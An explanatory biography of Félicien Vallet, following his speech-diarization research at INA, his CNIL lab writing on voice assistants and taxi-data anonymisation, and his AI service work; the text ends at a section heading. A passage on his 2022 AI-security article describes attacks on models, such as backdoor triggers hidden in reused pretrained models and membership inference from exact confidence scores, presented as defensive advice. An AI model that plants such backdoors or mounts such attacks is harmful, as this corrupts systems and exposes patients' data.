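# Félicien Vallet: from signal-processing research to head of the CNIL's AI service

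## Who is Félicien Vallet, and where has he worked?

Félicien Vallet is a French engineer and former speech-processing researcher who heads the artificial intelligence service of the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), France's independent data protection authority. English-language pages usually call the service the AI Department. His speaker profile at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) lists him in that post and includes a conference talk from 2025. A June 2026 copy of his undated author page on the CNIL's site still lists him as "Responsable IA de la CNIL", roughly "head of AI at the CNIL".

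The post matters because the CNIL can inspect and fine organisations that misuse personal data, which many AI systems are trained on. Vallet coordinates the authority's work on AI, so companies and public bodies that build or buy AI systems in France encounter his service through its guidance, its advice and sometimes an investigation.

His degrees have firm dates. His jobs mostly do not, and for two of them the best available answer is an interval.

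| Date | Degree or post | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Engineering degree, Télécom Paris | His published profiles |
| 2011 | Doctorate, Télécom Paris | His published profiles |
| Until at least about spring 2016 | Researcher at INA, the national audiovisual archive | A paper of May 2016 with his INA affiliation; no start date in the profiles |
| Between about May 2016 and June 2018 | Joins the CNIL | The gap between that paper and an article for the CNIL's innovation lab |
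| Between January and September 2023 | Becomes head of the AI service | The gap between the service's announcement and an interview that gives his title |

### Télécom Paris and INA

Télécom Paris is an engineering school, known as Télécom ParisTech when Vallet took his doctorate. The OECD's *Félicien Vallet*, an undated profile on its AI policy site, lists both of his degrees as computer science. *Félicien Vallet*, a short biography in the online magazine Polytechnique Insights, and the IAPP profile give the same dates in nearly the same words. All three probably draw on one biography supplied by Vallet or the CNIL, so they are weaker evidence than three independent sources would be, though nothing contradicts the dates.

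He then worked as a researcher at INA, the Institut national de l'audiovisuel, which keeps France's radio and television archives. A broadcast archive receives far more sound and video than its staff can review, and recordings that nobody has described are very hard to find again. Software that detects who is speaking, and when, helps archivists find them. *Speech Trax*, a May 2016 paper by Vallet, Uro and colleagues, starts from the growing volume of television and radio material and the need for efficient tools to index it at archives such as INA. Four of the paper's six authors, including Vallet, gave INA as their affiliation, and one came from Télécom ParisTech, where Vallet had studied.

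The profiles list his interests at INA as automatic information extraction, multimedia content analysis and speech signal processing. None gives the year he joined.

### The move to the CNIL

The Loi Informatique et Libertés of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL, which oversees how public and private bodies handle personal data in computer and paper files. The brochure *La CNIL en bref* (CNIL, 2026) describes four kinds of work: informing people and protecting their rights, advising organisations and the government, anticipating new technologies, and carrying out inspections and imposing penalties. The CNIL has 303 posts and a budget of €30.2 million. In 2025 it received 20,150 complaints and imposed fines of about €487 million.

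A college of 18 members runs the CNIL. They include members of parliament and representatives of the high courts, and they meet weekly to examine draft laws and the CNIL's own guidelines and recommendations. A separate panel, which the CNIL's president does not chair, decides on penalties. Vallet is on the staff, not in the college. His service may have drafted a given CNIL recommendation on AI, but the college adopted it, and it represents the institution's position.

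No published profile gives the date Vallet joined the CNIL. The paper on speaker tracking, published in May 2016, lists him at INA, though that affiliation may date from slightly earlier. The English version of the CNIL's *Félicien Vallet* lists an interview of 4 June 2018 with Paul Francis, an anonymisation researcher who had visited the CNIL's lab the month before. These dates leave a period of about two years in which he could have joined.

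The same author page allows a guess at when in that interval Vallet moved. It shows a count of 28 items under his name, and the Francis interview is the seventh newest, so the other 21 must date from June 2018 or before. Some may be French and English versions of one article, which would inflate the count, but even half that number would suggest that he had been writing for the lab for a good while by the summer of 2018. From June 2018 to January 2019, about one item appeared each month. At that pace, the 21 earlier ones would reach back to the autumn of 2016. This estimate is rough, but it makes 2016 or 2017 more likely than 2018.

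LINC is the CNIL's digital innovation laboratory. The CNIL's *Le LINC* (2026) lists four tasks for the lab: exploring how new technologies may affect privacy and civil liberties, exchanging ideas with companies, researchers and civil society, providing tools to staff and the public, and running experiments. A ten-year retrospective by the CNIL (2026) counts more than 300 articles since the lab's website opened in 2016. It also lists tools such as CookieViz, a browser extension that shows in real time which cookies a website places on a visitor's machine, and a program that guides organisations through a privacy impact assessment.

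Vallet wrote for LINC on anonymisation and other subjects, but it is unclear whether he ever worked there. The OECD profile describes him as a "regular contributor", and the lab's staff page of July 2026 does not list him among its six team members. He is not listed as a former member either, but this is weak evidence because that list has only one name. His profiles do not include the post he held at the CNIL before he took over the AI service.

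### Head of the AI service

The CNIL (2023) announced the new service on 26 January 2023. The announcement names Bertrand Pailhès, the director of technology and innovation, whose directorate would include the service, and Thomas Dautieu, the director in charge of legal advice, but it does not name a head for the service. The first dated page to call Vallet the head of the service is Polytechnique Insights' *Is it possible to regulate AI?* (2023), an interview of 20 September. His appointment therefore became public in the eight months between.

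Vallet's own account points to the early part of that period. On 27 September 2024, he and three CNIL colleagues appeared before Paris councillors, who were holding hearings on how the city should use AI. Émile Meunier, a Green councillor, had seen officials outmatched by hedge funds when he was an intern at the financial markets regulator. He asked how the CNIL recruited and kept good people when it had to compete with Google salaries. Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe, the CNIL's secretary general, conceded that recruitment was hard. He said some of his staff had given up the chance to double their pay, and suggested that the councillors ask his colleagues why they had joined the CNIL.

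Vallet answered briefly that the AI service was just being created and he wanted to try the experience. He then said that the applicants for its posts were of a high standard, and spoke of a younger generation that looks for meaning in its work.

The reason he gave was the chance to build something new. He did not mention a worry about AI or a wish to leave research, and it would be a stretch to infer either from a single sentence. The wording may not be exact, because the city's minutes of the hearing, the Ville de Paris's *5 ans après le rapport de 2018, quelles évolutions pour l’IA ?* (2024), contain some obvious slips, including a "Service fluvial" (a river department) at the CNIL, presumably a mishearing. But the gist is clear enough, and it fits someone who was there at the start or very soon after.

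Vallet's service has had at least three directors over it in a little more than three years. MLex's *Stefanini appointed as new AI and tech director at French privacy watchdog* (2026) reports that Rémi Stefanini took over responsibility for technology, innovation and AI from Michel Combot on 15 April 2026. Pailhès held the equivalent post in January 2023. The directorate has also added artificial intelligence to its name.

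### The two laws behind the job

In *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données*, Vallet (2024) summarized the history of data protection for an audience from French universities in October 2024 with five dates: the French law of 1978, the European directive of 1995, the creation of LINC in 2016, the GDPR's entry into application in 2018, and the creation of his own service in 2023. The last two are closely connected because the GDPR already covered much of what AI developers do before Europe had a law specifically for AI.

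The GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, governs what organisations may do with personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. This includes a name, a number plate, or a combination of facts that fits only one person. The CNIL's brochure lists the voice as an example, so under the GDPR the speakers whom Vallet's software picked out of television archives were a source of personal data.

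An organisation that holds such data needs a precise and lawful purpose for them. It may use only what that purpose requires, must limit how long it keeps them, and must keep them secure. People can ask to see the data about them, have errors corrected, object to the use or, in some cases, have the data erased. A company outside Europe must follow the same rules when it offers products or services to people in Europe.

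These rules apply to AI first of all at the training stage. A machine-learning system learns patterns from a large collection of examples, often photographs of people or their messages, medical images or customer records. Whoever gathers that collection is processing personal data, whatever the finished system is for. The rules are awkward to apply to this technique because a developer may want data that people gave to someone else for another purpose, may not know in advance which data will be useful, and may want to keep the data for the next version.

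A model can also retain personal data from its training. Dutheillet de Lamothe gave the Paris councillors the example of a system trained on water-supply records that contain customers' names. When someone later asks about a particular customer, the system outputs her consumption, address and meter code. This looks like a leak to the customer, but nobody has broken into the system; the model has reproduced part of its training data. Ordinary use can also expose personal data. An official who pastes a meeting transcript into a chatbot to get a summary has handed over personal data about everyone in the room, and the summary will probably contain some too.

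The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, adds duties that depend on what a system does and how much risk it creates. It bans some uses and places heavier obligations on systems it classes as high-risk, and its provisions take effect in stages. When an employer uses a program to sort job applications, the GDPR covers where the candidates' data came from, what the employer may do with them, and how long they stay on file, while the AI Act covers the program itself because it affects who gets work. The Act can also apply to an AI system that was built without personal data.

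The two jobs overlap enough that the CNIL wanted both. In Paris, Dutheillet de Lamothe argued that the authority should supervise the Act in fields that involve a lot of personal data, such as biometric checks, cameras with automated analysis and software that reads CVs, because its staff already dealt with the same questions of risk, transparency and security there. He added that the decision belonged to the government and parliament, which had not yet made it. The position had changed by May 2026. MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026) describes the CNIL as the designated supervisory authority under the Act, while Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches* describes it as still preparing for new responsibilities. Both can be true if the designation came before most of the work. Neither description establishes how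 much of the Act the CNIL is responsible for, or therefore how much Vallet's job has grown.

### Roles outside the CNIL

Vallet also sits on the Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy at the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies. The OECD lists him under "Government" in ONE AI, its wider network of AI experts, so he is there as an official of a public authority, although the site carries a disclaimer that contributors' opinions are their own.

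He also speaks at outside events, often to the lawyers and compliance staff who have to apply the rules. At the IAPP's French conference in 2023, he discussed how AI projects could comply with existing law and the coming EU regulation. That year he also spoke at another IAPP event, in a session called "Can Generative AI Survive the GDPR?". He spoke in a session on enforcement and fines under the AI Act in 2024, and in 2025 he spoke in one on web scraping, the automated copying of web pages that supplies many AI developers with training data.

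## What did his signal-processing research achieve?

Vallet's research made computers better at working out who is speaking in a television talk show, mainly by using the picture as well as the sound. He later helped build a system at INA that searched broadcasts for the voices of well-known people. The talk-show results were good for their time, but the tests covered only two French programmes.

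The computer-science bibliography dblp lists twelve publications under his name from 2007 to 2018, including his thesis. The earliest has 35 authors from a European research network called K-Space, so it is hard to tell what he contributed. His contribution is clearer in the papers on talk shows, most of which he wrote with the same three people.

### The thesis and its supervisors

Vallet's thesis, *Structuration automatique de talk shows télévisés* (2011), is about automatically finding the structure of talk shows. An archivist who opens a three-hour recording wants to know where the musical passages and film extracts are, when a new guest arrives, and which parts feature the main guest. Much of this can be worked out from who speaks when, because talk shows are built around conversation between the host and the guests. According to Vallet, Essid and colleagues in *High-level tv talk show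 structuring centered on speakers' interventions* (2012), researchers had scarcely studied the genre, although it dates from the 1950s.

Télécom ParisTech's *Research Report 2009–2011* (2012) lists Vallet among the doctoral students of its audio group. Gaël Richard headed the group, and Slim Essid was on its permanent staff. Vallet's thesis was a joint project with INA, where Jean Carrive, his third regular co-author, was a researcher.

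Richard probably supervised the thesis, with Essid and Carrive closely involved. This is inferred from Richard's position and the papers the four men wrote together from 2008, and the formal arrangement may have been different. All three had relevant expertise. Richard works on the analysis and automatic indexing of sound, Essid had written a thesis on automatic audio classification, and Carrive had written his with INA on classifying audiovisual sequences.

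The group, now called ADASP (Audio Data Analysis and Signal Processing), lists among its former members Essid, who left in 2025 and works at NVIDIA, and Vallet, whom it describes as "Privacy Technologist with CNIL". That description is out of date, but he probably held that post before he took over the AI service.

### Why talk shows are harder than meetings

Speaker diarization divides a recording into segments by speaker, without advance information about who the speakers are or how many there are. It produces labels such as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", which somebody still has to match to names.

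When Vallet began, most diarization research dealt with meetings and news broadcasts. In *A Multimodal Approach to Speaker Diarization on TV Talk-Shows* (2013), Vallet, Essid and Carrive compared a standard collection of recorded meetings with *Le Grand Échiquier*, a variety talk show that Jacques Chancel presented live each month from 1972 to 1986. The meetings had 5 speakers on average and the talk show had 16. The talk show also had applause, laughter, music and film extracts, and its guests interrupted each other and left almost no silence between turns. It was recorded with better microphones, but they did not make up for these difficulties.

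Speaking time was also much less equal. The host and main guest did most of the talking, while some of the others spoke for only a few seconds, which gives software very little speech to learn their voices from.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers tested a diarization system that had done very well on meetings. It did much worse on *Le Grand Échiquier*, correctly recognising only about a third of the people on the set.

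### Two ways of counting errors

The usual score is the diarization error rate, the share of scored time that a system gets wrong. It counts time assigned to the wrong speaker, time when the system reports speech but nobody is speaking, and time when it misses speech. Some versions also count time when several people talk at once and the system doesn't label all of them. Because the system's labels are anonymous, the scoring software first matches them to the real speakers in the way that gives the lowest error.

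For a talk show this score can be misleading. A program that recognises the host and the main guest will do well on it even if it confuses everyone else, and for an archive the minor guests may matter just as much. Vallet and his co-authors therefore proposed a second measure, which they called "unipond". It works out an error rate for each person separately and takes the plain average:

equal-weight error = (w₁/t₁ + w₂/t₂ + … + wₙ/tₙ) / n

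Here n is the number of speakers, t is the time a given person speaks, and w is the part of that time the program mislabels.

Suppose one person speaks for 90 seconds, all correctly labelled, and another speaks for 10 seconds, all wrongly labelled. The usual error rate is 10 seconds out of 100, or 10%. The equal-weight error rate is the average of the two speakers' rates, 0% and 100%, which is 50%.

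The new measure also has a weakness, because it gives people who barely speak as much weight as the main speakers. If ten people appear in a programme and one of them says a single sentence, that sentence decides a tenth of the score. A third measure, "semipond", is a compromise that bases half of the score on the main speakers together and half on everyone else. The 2013 article reports the different scores side by side, which seems the right choice because an improvement for the host can hide a lack of improvement for the guests.

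### Recognising people by their clothes

The central idea of the talk-show work is that viewers mostly see the person they hear. A television director chooses one camera at a time and generally tries to follow the speaker, so the picture helps identify whose voice is on the soundtrack.

To use that clue, it was easier to recognise people by their clothing than by their faces. Faces were difficult to recognise with the methods of the time because the cameras moved, the lighting changed, and people turned their heads. Clothing keeps its colour when the wearer turns away, and production teams often choose what people wear so that viewers will not confuse them.

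In *Descripteurs visuels robustes pour l'identification de locuteurs dans des émissions télévisées* (2010), Vallet, Essid and colleagues tested the idea on one episode of *Le Grand Échiquier*. Their program looked for faces in each frame, kept the largest, and drew a rectangle below it to capture the chest. Face detectors often fail for a few frames, so the program also tracked points on the face and clothes and used their movement to fill in the missing positions. It then averaged the main colours in the rectangle, using only enough of them to cover at least 40% of its area. This reduced the noise when, for example, the speaker's hands passed in front of the jacket.

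It described the sound with 13 numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. These summarise how the energy in a short piece of sound is spread between low and high frequencies, on a scale that roughly follows human hearing. This spread differs between voices, so the numbers help to tell speakers apart.

A support vector machine then learned to separate the speakers. This method takes labelled examples of two classes and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It can tolerate some examples on the wrong side, which is useful when the labels contain mistakes. With more than two speakers, the program trains one classifier for each pair and combines their outputs.

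This first version needed an archivist to pick out one clip of 4 to 15 seconds for each speaker, and the program would then find the rest of that person's speech. The experiment simulated the archivist's choice by picking clips at random, and repeated this 100 times.

The programme lasted 3.5 hours and contained a little over an hour and a half of speech. Ten people spoke, in 1,048 turns averaging 5.3 seconds, and two of them did about 70% of the talking.

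| What the program used | Usual error rate | Equal-weight error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voice alone | 35.4% | 52.1% |
| Voice and average clothing colour | 27.5% | 43.4% |
| Voice, clothing colour and direction of acceleration | 27.4% | 44.3% |
| Voice, clothing colour and strength of acceleration | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Voice and colours of the whole picture | 52.1% | 53.7% |

Adding the average clothing colour cut errors by more than a fifth on the usual measure. Using the colours of the whole picture gave much worse results than sound alone, so the gain came from focusing on the clothing, not just from having more data. The movement features, meant to capture each speaker's gestures, added almost nothing.

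The 100 repetitions show that the result did not depend on a lucky choice of clips, but it may have depended on the programme, because all ten speakers came from one evening's television. The gain might have been much smaller if many of the guests had worn dark suits.

### The automatic version of 2013

The next step was to do without the archivist. Vallet's group had already tried adding visual information to an existing diarization system, in work with Simon Bozonnet and Nicholas Evans of the research institute Eurecom. It helped the system get started, but combining sound and picture in the later stages was hardly better than using sound alone. The 2013 article therefore kept the support vector machines and had the program collect its own training examples, in these steps:

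1. The program divides the video into shots and keeps the long ones that show a large face. Directors often use short shots for reactions, so a person in a long shot is more likely to be the one talking.
2. It checks whether the person's lips are moving. To do this it follows a grid of points around the mouth and subtracts the movement of the head, since a nod would otherwise look like speech.
3. It groups the remaining shots by the colour of the clothes and stops at 40 groups, although it expects no more than 20 speakers. One person may end up in several groups, but few groups mix different people.
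4. It merges groups whose voices sound alike. Ideally, one group remains for each speaker.
5. It trains the support vector machines on these groups and uses them to label the rest of the speech by voice.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because if the program merged two people too early, it would learn a single voice from both and could not easily correct the error. Splitting one person into several groups is less serious because comparing the voices can still fix it.

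A second version of the system also used clothing when it labelled the rest of the programme. This was risky because the camera may be showing someone who is only listening. The system therefore learned, for each speaker, which combinations of results from the voice and clothing classifiers were normal when that person was both visible and talking. It used the clothing result when a new moment fitted this pattern, and the voice result otherwise.

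Vallet and colleagues used six programmes of *Le Grand Échiquier*, three to adjust the system and three, lasting about eight hours, to test it. On the test programmes, the first version's usual error rate was up to 7.8 percentage points lower than the meeting system's, and its equal-weight rate was up to 14 points lower. The second gain is more impressive because it means the system had become better at recognising the minor guests.

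The second version improved the usual rate further but did less for the equal-weight rate. The researchers expected this because relying on clothing can correct the label on a stretch of speech but cannot create a group for a guest whom the earlier steps missed. The program also tended to assign other people's speech to the main speakers, and it often credited the host's short questions to the main guest he was interrupting.

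The researchers then tried the system on *On n'a pas tout dit*, a faster comic talk show that Laurent Ruquier presented in 2007 and 2008. They adjusted two settings on one episode and tested the result on three others, which lasted 2 hours 45 minutes. The scores followed the same pattern, though overlapping speech caused far more trouble.

This is decent evidence that the method was not specific to one programme, but the researchers selected the speech sections partly from human annotations, so the system did not have to find the speech itself. They expected a fully automatic version to do at least as well but did not test one. They also could not evaluate the lip detector directly, because nobody had marked which visible faces were speaking. They could report only that adding it improved the final scores by three to four points.

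Newer methods have since replaced these. Most of the current doctoral students ADASP lists work on deep learning, in which neural networks learn their own features from data. According to ADASP, diarization researchers have turned to speech separation to deal with overlapping voices. Combining sound and picture has lasted longer. SAMOVAR's *Avis de soutenance de Monsieur Yannis Tevissen* announces the defence of a thesis on multimodal diarization in December 2023.

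### Putting names to voices at INA

An archivist can use diarization to find out that the same person speaks in the third minute and the fortieth, but not who that person is. To identify speakers, a system needs a sample of each person's voice, and collecting thousands of samples by hand would take far too long.

In *An Effortless Way To Create Large-Scale Datasets For Famous Speakers* (2014), François Salmon and Vallet proposed a quicker way to label recordings of well-known people. They assumed that when a name appears on screen during a television news programme, the person named is speaking. Their software read the captions in about 5,000 hours of news, matched them to INA's list of known people, and attached each name to the speech heard at that moment. The assumption was correct about 72% of the time, and only a few people spoke for long enough to provide a reliable sample.

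An error rate above 25% is too high for training data, so for Speech Trax, the speaker-tracking system that INA presented in 2016, Vallet and colleagues had people check the collected segments through a web page. They also searched online for videos of people who seldom appeared on the news. The collection covered 2,290 people and about 120 hours of speech, an average of just over three minutes per person. The "effortless" method still required considerable manual work, though much less than starting from nothing.

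Speech Trax turned each stretch of speech into an i-vector, a compact list of numbers that reflects both the voice and the recording conditions. This was the leading method in 2016. The main test covered the 1,290 people with enough material. The researchers never used the same broadcast for both training and testing a given speaker, because the system might then have recognised the sound of the room instead of the voice.

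The equal error rate, measured at the setting where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects voices equally often, was 7.3% for single segments and 6.2% when the system used all of a person's speech in a programme. Even at 6.2%, the system would produce about 80 false matches per voice, because each voice has 1,289 wrong candidates. Precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, is more useful to an archivist. At the programme level it was 69.5%, and the system found 67.4% of the true matches. The right person was usually among the first ten candidates, so the system would have been more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for naming people unaided.

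The test was also easier than real archive work because the system already had a sample of every speaker's voice, whereas real programmes include many unknown speakers. INA's public demonstration was closer to normal conditions, using about 250 hours of television and radio from six channels in March 2014. The system identified 533 people, 389 of them on only one channel. The paper gives no error rate for the demonstration but describes some mistakes. For example, the system often misidentified other people speaking by phone as one man, whose voice sample probably included a telephone recording.

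The authors called Speech Trax a first attempt and wrote that it would need a faster search method to work at INA's scale. The archive already held more than 1.1 million hours of broadcasts in 2013, over four thousand times as much as the demonstration used. It is unclear whether INA ever put the system into everyday use.

### Programme structure and women's speaking time

Vallet also returned to the question of his thesis with a different approach. Between 2014 and 2017, he published three papers with Bingqing Qu, Carrive and Guillaume Gravier on recurring programmes, such as daily shows. Qu was the first author of all three, so Qu probably did most of the work.

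In his thesis, Vallet looked for structure within a talk show, chiefly through its speakers. In his papers with Qu, he compared episodes of the same programme. If most episodes open with a title sequence and then alternate between a presenter and reports, a computer can infer that order without anyone labelling the parts first. He and Qu called this grammatical inference, because it resembles working out the rules of a language from example sentences. One paper used multiple sequence alignment, which lines up several sequences to show what they have in common. Biologists use the same technique to compare DNA.

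His last research paper in the bibliography, *An Open-Source Speaker Gender Detection Framework for Monitoring Gender Equality*, appeared in 2018, probably after he had left INA for the CNIL. David Doukhan was the first author, and Vallet's other co-authors were Carrive and two academic partners from the Speech Trax project, Anthony Larcher and Sylvain Meignier. Software of this kind classifies voices as male or female, so researchers can estimate women's share of speaking time on a channel. It does not need to identify the speakers, and it can cover far more broadcasting than people could time by hand.

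## What did he work on at the CNIL's innovation lab?

Vallet wrote for LINC about voice technology, anonymisation and the security of AI systems, and he interviewed researchers. His most substantial credited work there is a 2020 white paper on voice assistants, which he edited with Martin Biéri. He had a much smaller credited role in CabAnon, the lab's experiment with New York taxi records.

In June 2026, his author page at LINC listed 28 items, including at least one article in both French and English. An English copy of the page from July 2025 showed a count of 27, so the lab may have added an article or a translation since. He is the only named author of the nine pieces below.

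| Date | Piece | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Interview with Paul Francis | Anonymisation |
| September 2018 | Introduction to an article by Francis | New York taxi data |
| September 2018 | Interview with Juan Carlos Zuniga and Mathieu Cunche | Privacy in technical standards |
| October 2018 | Interview with Chloé Clavel | Emotion recognition |
| November 2018 | Interview with Glen Weyl | Collective action on online rights |
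| January 2019 | Interview with Ansgar Koene | Young people and biased algorithms |
| May and June 2019 | *Les droits de la voix*, in two parts | Recording and imitating voices |
| January 2022 | Article on protecting AI systems | Security |

These dates weaken the estimate that Vallet joined the CNIL in 2016 or 2017, which assumed that most of the 28 items were older than June 2018. At least three items, and possibly more, are newer than the Koene interview. He could have joined at any time between about May 2016 and June 2018.

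### Voice assistants and the law

Smart speakers with voice assistants reached French homes in 2017, and LINC began publishing articles about them. The first part of Vallet's *Les droits de la voix* ("The rights of the voice") covers machines that listen, and the second covers machines that speak. In its footnotes, the CNIL's white paper *On the Record* (2020) cites the first part on recording people without their knowledge and the second on fraud with synthetic voices.

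The white paper credits Biéri and Vallet as "editors", probably a translation of *rédacteurs*, the French word for writers. Five colleagues helped them, and the paper carries a notice that its views are not necessarily the CNIL's. The two men presented it on 7 September 2020. *French DPA (CNIL) published its White Paper*, an article on the site AI-Regulation, describes both as engineers for LINC. This is the best evidence that Vallet worked in the lab as well as writing for it.

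A listener can often guess a speaker's age, sex, region and mood from the voice alone, and software can attempt the same. A voice may also carry signs of education, social background and health. Speech problems appear early in Parkinson's disease, for example, and researchers have spent years trying to detect the disease from recordings. But Jean-François Bonastre, a speech-processing professor in Avignon, told LINC in 2017 that nobody could yet read all this information reliably enough to use it, "perhaps fortunately".

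Under the GDPR, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, but stricter rules may apply depending on what it contains and how someone uses it. If a bank transcribes a customer's phone call, it is processing ordinary personal data, unless the customer mentions something like their religion or trade union membership. Article 9 classes such information as sensitive and forbids organisations to process it unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent.

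If the bank compares the caller's voice with a stored sample to confirm her identity, it is processing biometric data, which is also sensitive. A voice counts as biometric data when the processing aims to identify a particular person, so the system Vallet helped build at INA to find famous speakers handled biometric data. If the bank's software instead judges whether the caller is angry, the result has no special legal status, although she may find this more intrusive than the identity check.

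The law is strict about biometric data partly because people can't replace their voice like a stolen password, and others can record it from a distance. The CNIL has nevertheless authorised several banks to test voice authentication, on condition that customers keep control of their biometric data.

A voice assistant creates a further problem because it has to listen all the time. On standby, it holds a few seconds of sound in temporary memory and checks them for its wake word. When it detects the word, it streams what follows, often to the designer's servers, which may check the word again to catch false alarms. If the user has registered a voice sample, the system may also identify who is speaking. It then transcribes and interprets the request, fetches the answer and reads it aloud. A false alarm that gets past both checks can send part of a private conversation to a company.

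Several organisations may handle a single voice request. A question about a bank balance, for example, can pass through the speaker, the assistant designer's servers and the bank's servers. The white paper therefore has separate advice for designers, application developers, companies that build assistants into their products, organisations that install them, and users. It recommends that anyone processing voice data follow the main data protection principles, including being open about how they use the data. It also applies the GDPR to three cases: everyday requests, banking by voice, and the reuse of recordings to improve the service.

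The section on synthetic voices is the most outdated part of the CNIL's 2020 white paper, because voice cloning has improved a great deal since then. The CNIL judged clones made from small samples unsatisfactory, although it cited a company that had lost €220,000 to a fake voice in 2019.

### The New York taxi records

In 2014 Chris Whong, an urban planner, obtained records of New York taxi trips and put them online. A scrambled code replaced each taxi's licence number, but Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, showed that the records could still reveal the identities and addresses of drivers and passengers, according to *Is anonymized data worthless?* (2018), an article from the French research institute Carnot TSN.

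Removing names and licence numbers from taxi records is not enough to protect passengers' privacy, because the place and time of a trip can identify it. Someone who sees a colleague get into a taxi outside the office late at night can look for that trip in the records and learn where she went.

LINC's *CabAnon* (2017) announced an experiment on the taxi records to test many people's belief that data can be useful or anonymous, but not both. In a progress update also titled *CabAnon*, Toubiana (2017) explained that the team first replaced exact locations with postal-code zones, as Uber did. This left some passengers exposed, because only one taxi might leave a given zone at a quiet hour.

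The team therefore also made the times less exact by grouping them into slots. It set a minimum of ten trips starting in the same zone and slot, and ten ending in the same zone and slot. This is a form of k-anonymity, which hides each record among at least k similar ones (here, 10). The team could keep 95.5% of about 173 million trips with half-hour slots and 81.4% with five-minute slots.

This method can still reveal where a passenger went. If ten passengers leave one zone together and all go to the same place, anyone who knows where one of them started also knows her destination. A stricter condition, l-diversity, would require several different destinations. Toubiana estimated that requiring two would leave 46% of the trips and requiring three would leave 29%, but both figures are doubtful because his published query appears to apply a different test, keeping routes that several passengers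 shared. He decided the project did not need the condition because the earlier step had already removed many trips. That is a weak reason, since the remaining passengers could still share a destination.

The less exact data were still useful. Estelle Hary, the project's designer, mapped them and found places in Brooklyn where people took taxis for the last part of their journey home. A shared private service could fill those gaps in the bus network, and its planners would not need anyone's exact address. But New York suited the test because it has so many taxi trips. The same rules would probably remove far more of the data in a small town.

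The CNIL concluded that anonymity has degrees. An organisation could publish a fully anonymised version of its data and give selected users more detailed versions under tighter control, as Carnot TSN reported.

Toubiana signed the account of the method, and LINC lists the articles on the results under Hary's name. Vallet may have helped, but his known byline on the project is on a follow-up from September 2018, in which he briefly introduces a republished article by Paul Francis of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems.

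In that article, *Anonymity vs Usability*, Francis (2018) tried a different approach on the taxi data. His system, Diffix, leaves the original records in a database and anonymises the answer to each question by adding small random errors or withholding details that apply to too few people. Diffix gave nearly the same travel times to LaGuardia airport as the raw data. It also withheld the figure for drivers who worked every day of the year, because there were only two.

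Francis' article does not establish that Diffix would have done better at CabAnon's task. He configured Diffix to protect the drivers, while CabAnon's main concern was the passengers' journeys. He had also co-founded Aircloak, which offered Diffix to customers. Saarland Informatics Campus' *French Data Protection Authority CNIL Republishes Francis' Article* presented the republication as the CNIL's recognition of the method's benefits, but Vallet's introduction contains no such endorsement.

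### Interviews with researchers

Vallet's interviews print the questions under LINC's name, and the opinions in them are the guests'. In *We can achieve very good anonymity and still provide useful analytics* (Vallet, June 2018), Francis complained that academics had become so afraid of failure that they had retreated to differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much published results can reveal about any one person. Francis thought it had very little practical use. Vallet recommends differential privacy in his own 2022 article as one way to protect AI systems, so it would be wrong to attribute Francis's view to him.

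Vallet also asked about a programme that paid people up to $5,000 for breaking Diffix, and remarked that such a programme was only as good as its attackers. Francis replied that 35 people had requested accounts and two attacks had succeeded. He avoided the word "guarantee" because Diffix was too complex to be proved safe mathematically.

Chloé Clavel, who worked on emotion recognition at Télécom Paris, explained how software might detect feelings in a voice. Fear tends to make speech louder, higher and faster, while sadness and boredom make it lower, weaker and slower. But she said researchers disagreed about what an emotion is. The interview's title gives her view that machines do "not yet" interpret emotions better than people.

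In *Young users are exposed to services built by adults*, Vallet (2019) interviewed Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham, who studied how algorithms affect 13- to 17-year-olds. Koene argued that teenagers rely heavily on services designed for adults. His team ran two-hour "youth juries", in which teenagers discussed what data websites used about them and recommended rules for social media. He was also leading work on a technical standard to help developers find and reduce bias in their systems.

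The other two interviews were about who should defend privacy, and LINC used the argument of each as its headline. Glen Weyl, a researcher at Microsoft, called for people to organise collectively to exercise their rights online. Zuniga and Cunche said that the organisations that set technical standards still did not consider privacy systematically.

### Protecting AI systems

Vallet gave his own advice most fully in these years in a bylined article on measures to protect AI systems. LINC later combined it with two other articles in *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA* (2022). One sorts attacks by their aim, such as fooling a finished system, corrupting its training, or stealing data from it. The other explains how to assess the risks. Vallet may have written these two as well.

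In *AI System Security* (2022), Vallet writes that no measure can make an AI system completely secure, but that precautions at each stage can make attacks harder and less damaging. He also notes that AI systems, like other computer systems, need the usual protections, such as restricted access.

Vallet's examples include medical diagnosis and finding tumours. A hospital that followed his advice when building a tumour-detection program for scans would first remove names and other direct identifiers. Its developers could then explore more data than the finished program would need, and would cut the data to the minimum once they had chosen a model. He wants developers to separate these two phases clearly because they may have different purposes and legal bases under the GDPR.

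The developers might save time by adapting a general image-recognition model. They would need to check where it came from, because an attacker could have hidden a backdoor in it, a trigger that makes it malfunction.

The finished program might report low, medium or high confidence instead of an exact score. Exact scores can help an attacker work out whether a particular person's scan was in the training data. If all the training scans came from cancer patients, this would reveal that person's diagnosis. The program should also be able to answer "don't know", and a doctor could check its results. Less exact scores might make the program less useful to the doctor, and Vallet acknowledges that protection must be balanced against usefulness.

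The article is thorough, but it does not rank the measures. It includes techniques such as pruning, or removing connections from a neural network, which Vallet describes only as a way to make the network smaller and faster. A beginner would struggle to know where to start, and many organisations were beginners. In a survey cited in the LINC dossier, 25 of 28 organisations did not know how to secure their AI systems.

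In April 2023 the lab published a series on generative AI that covered how chatbots learn, which laws apply to them, and experiments with using them at work. LINC's index of AI articles lists no authors for the series, so it cannot be reliably credited to Vallet.

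## What does the AI service do under him, and what has he said about regulating AI?

Vallet's service helps organisations apply the GDPR to AI, mostly by publishing guidance, and advises the rest of the CNIL on cases that involve AI. It has only six people. In public, Vallet usually explains the CNIL's approach and seldom argues for his own, but he has openly acknowledged that the authority could not yet do much to audit AI systems.

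### Why the CNIL wanted an AI team

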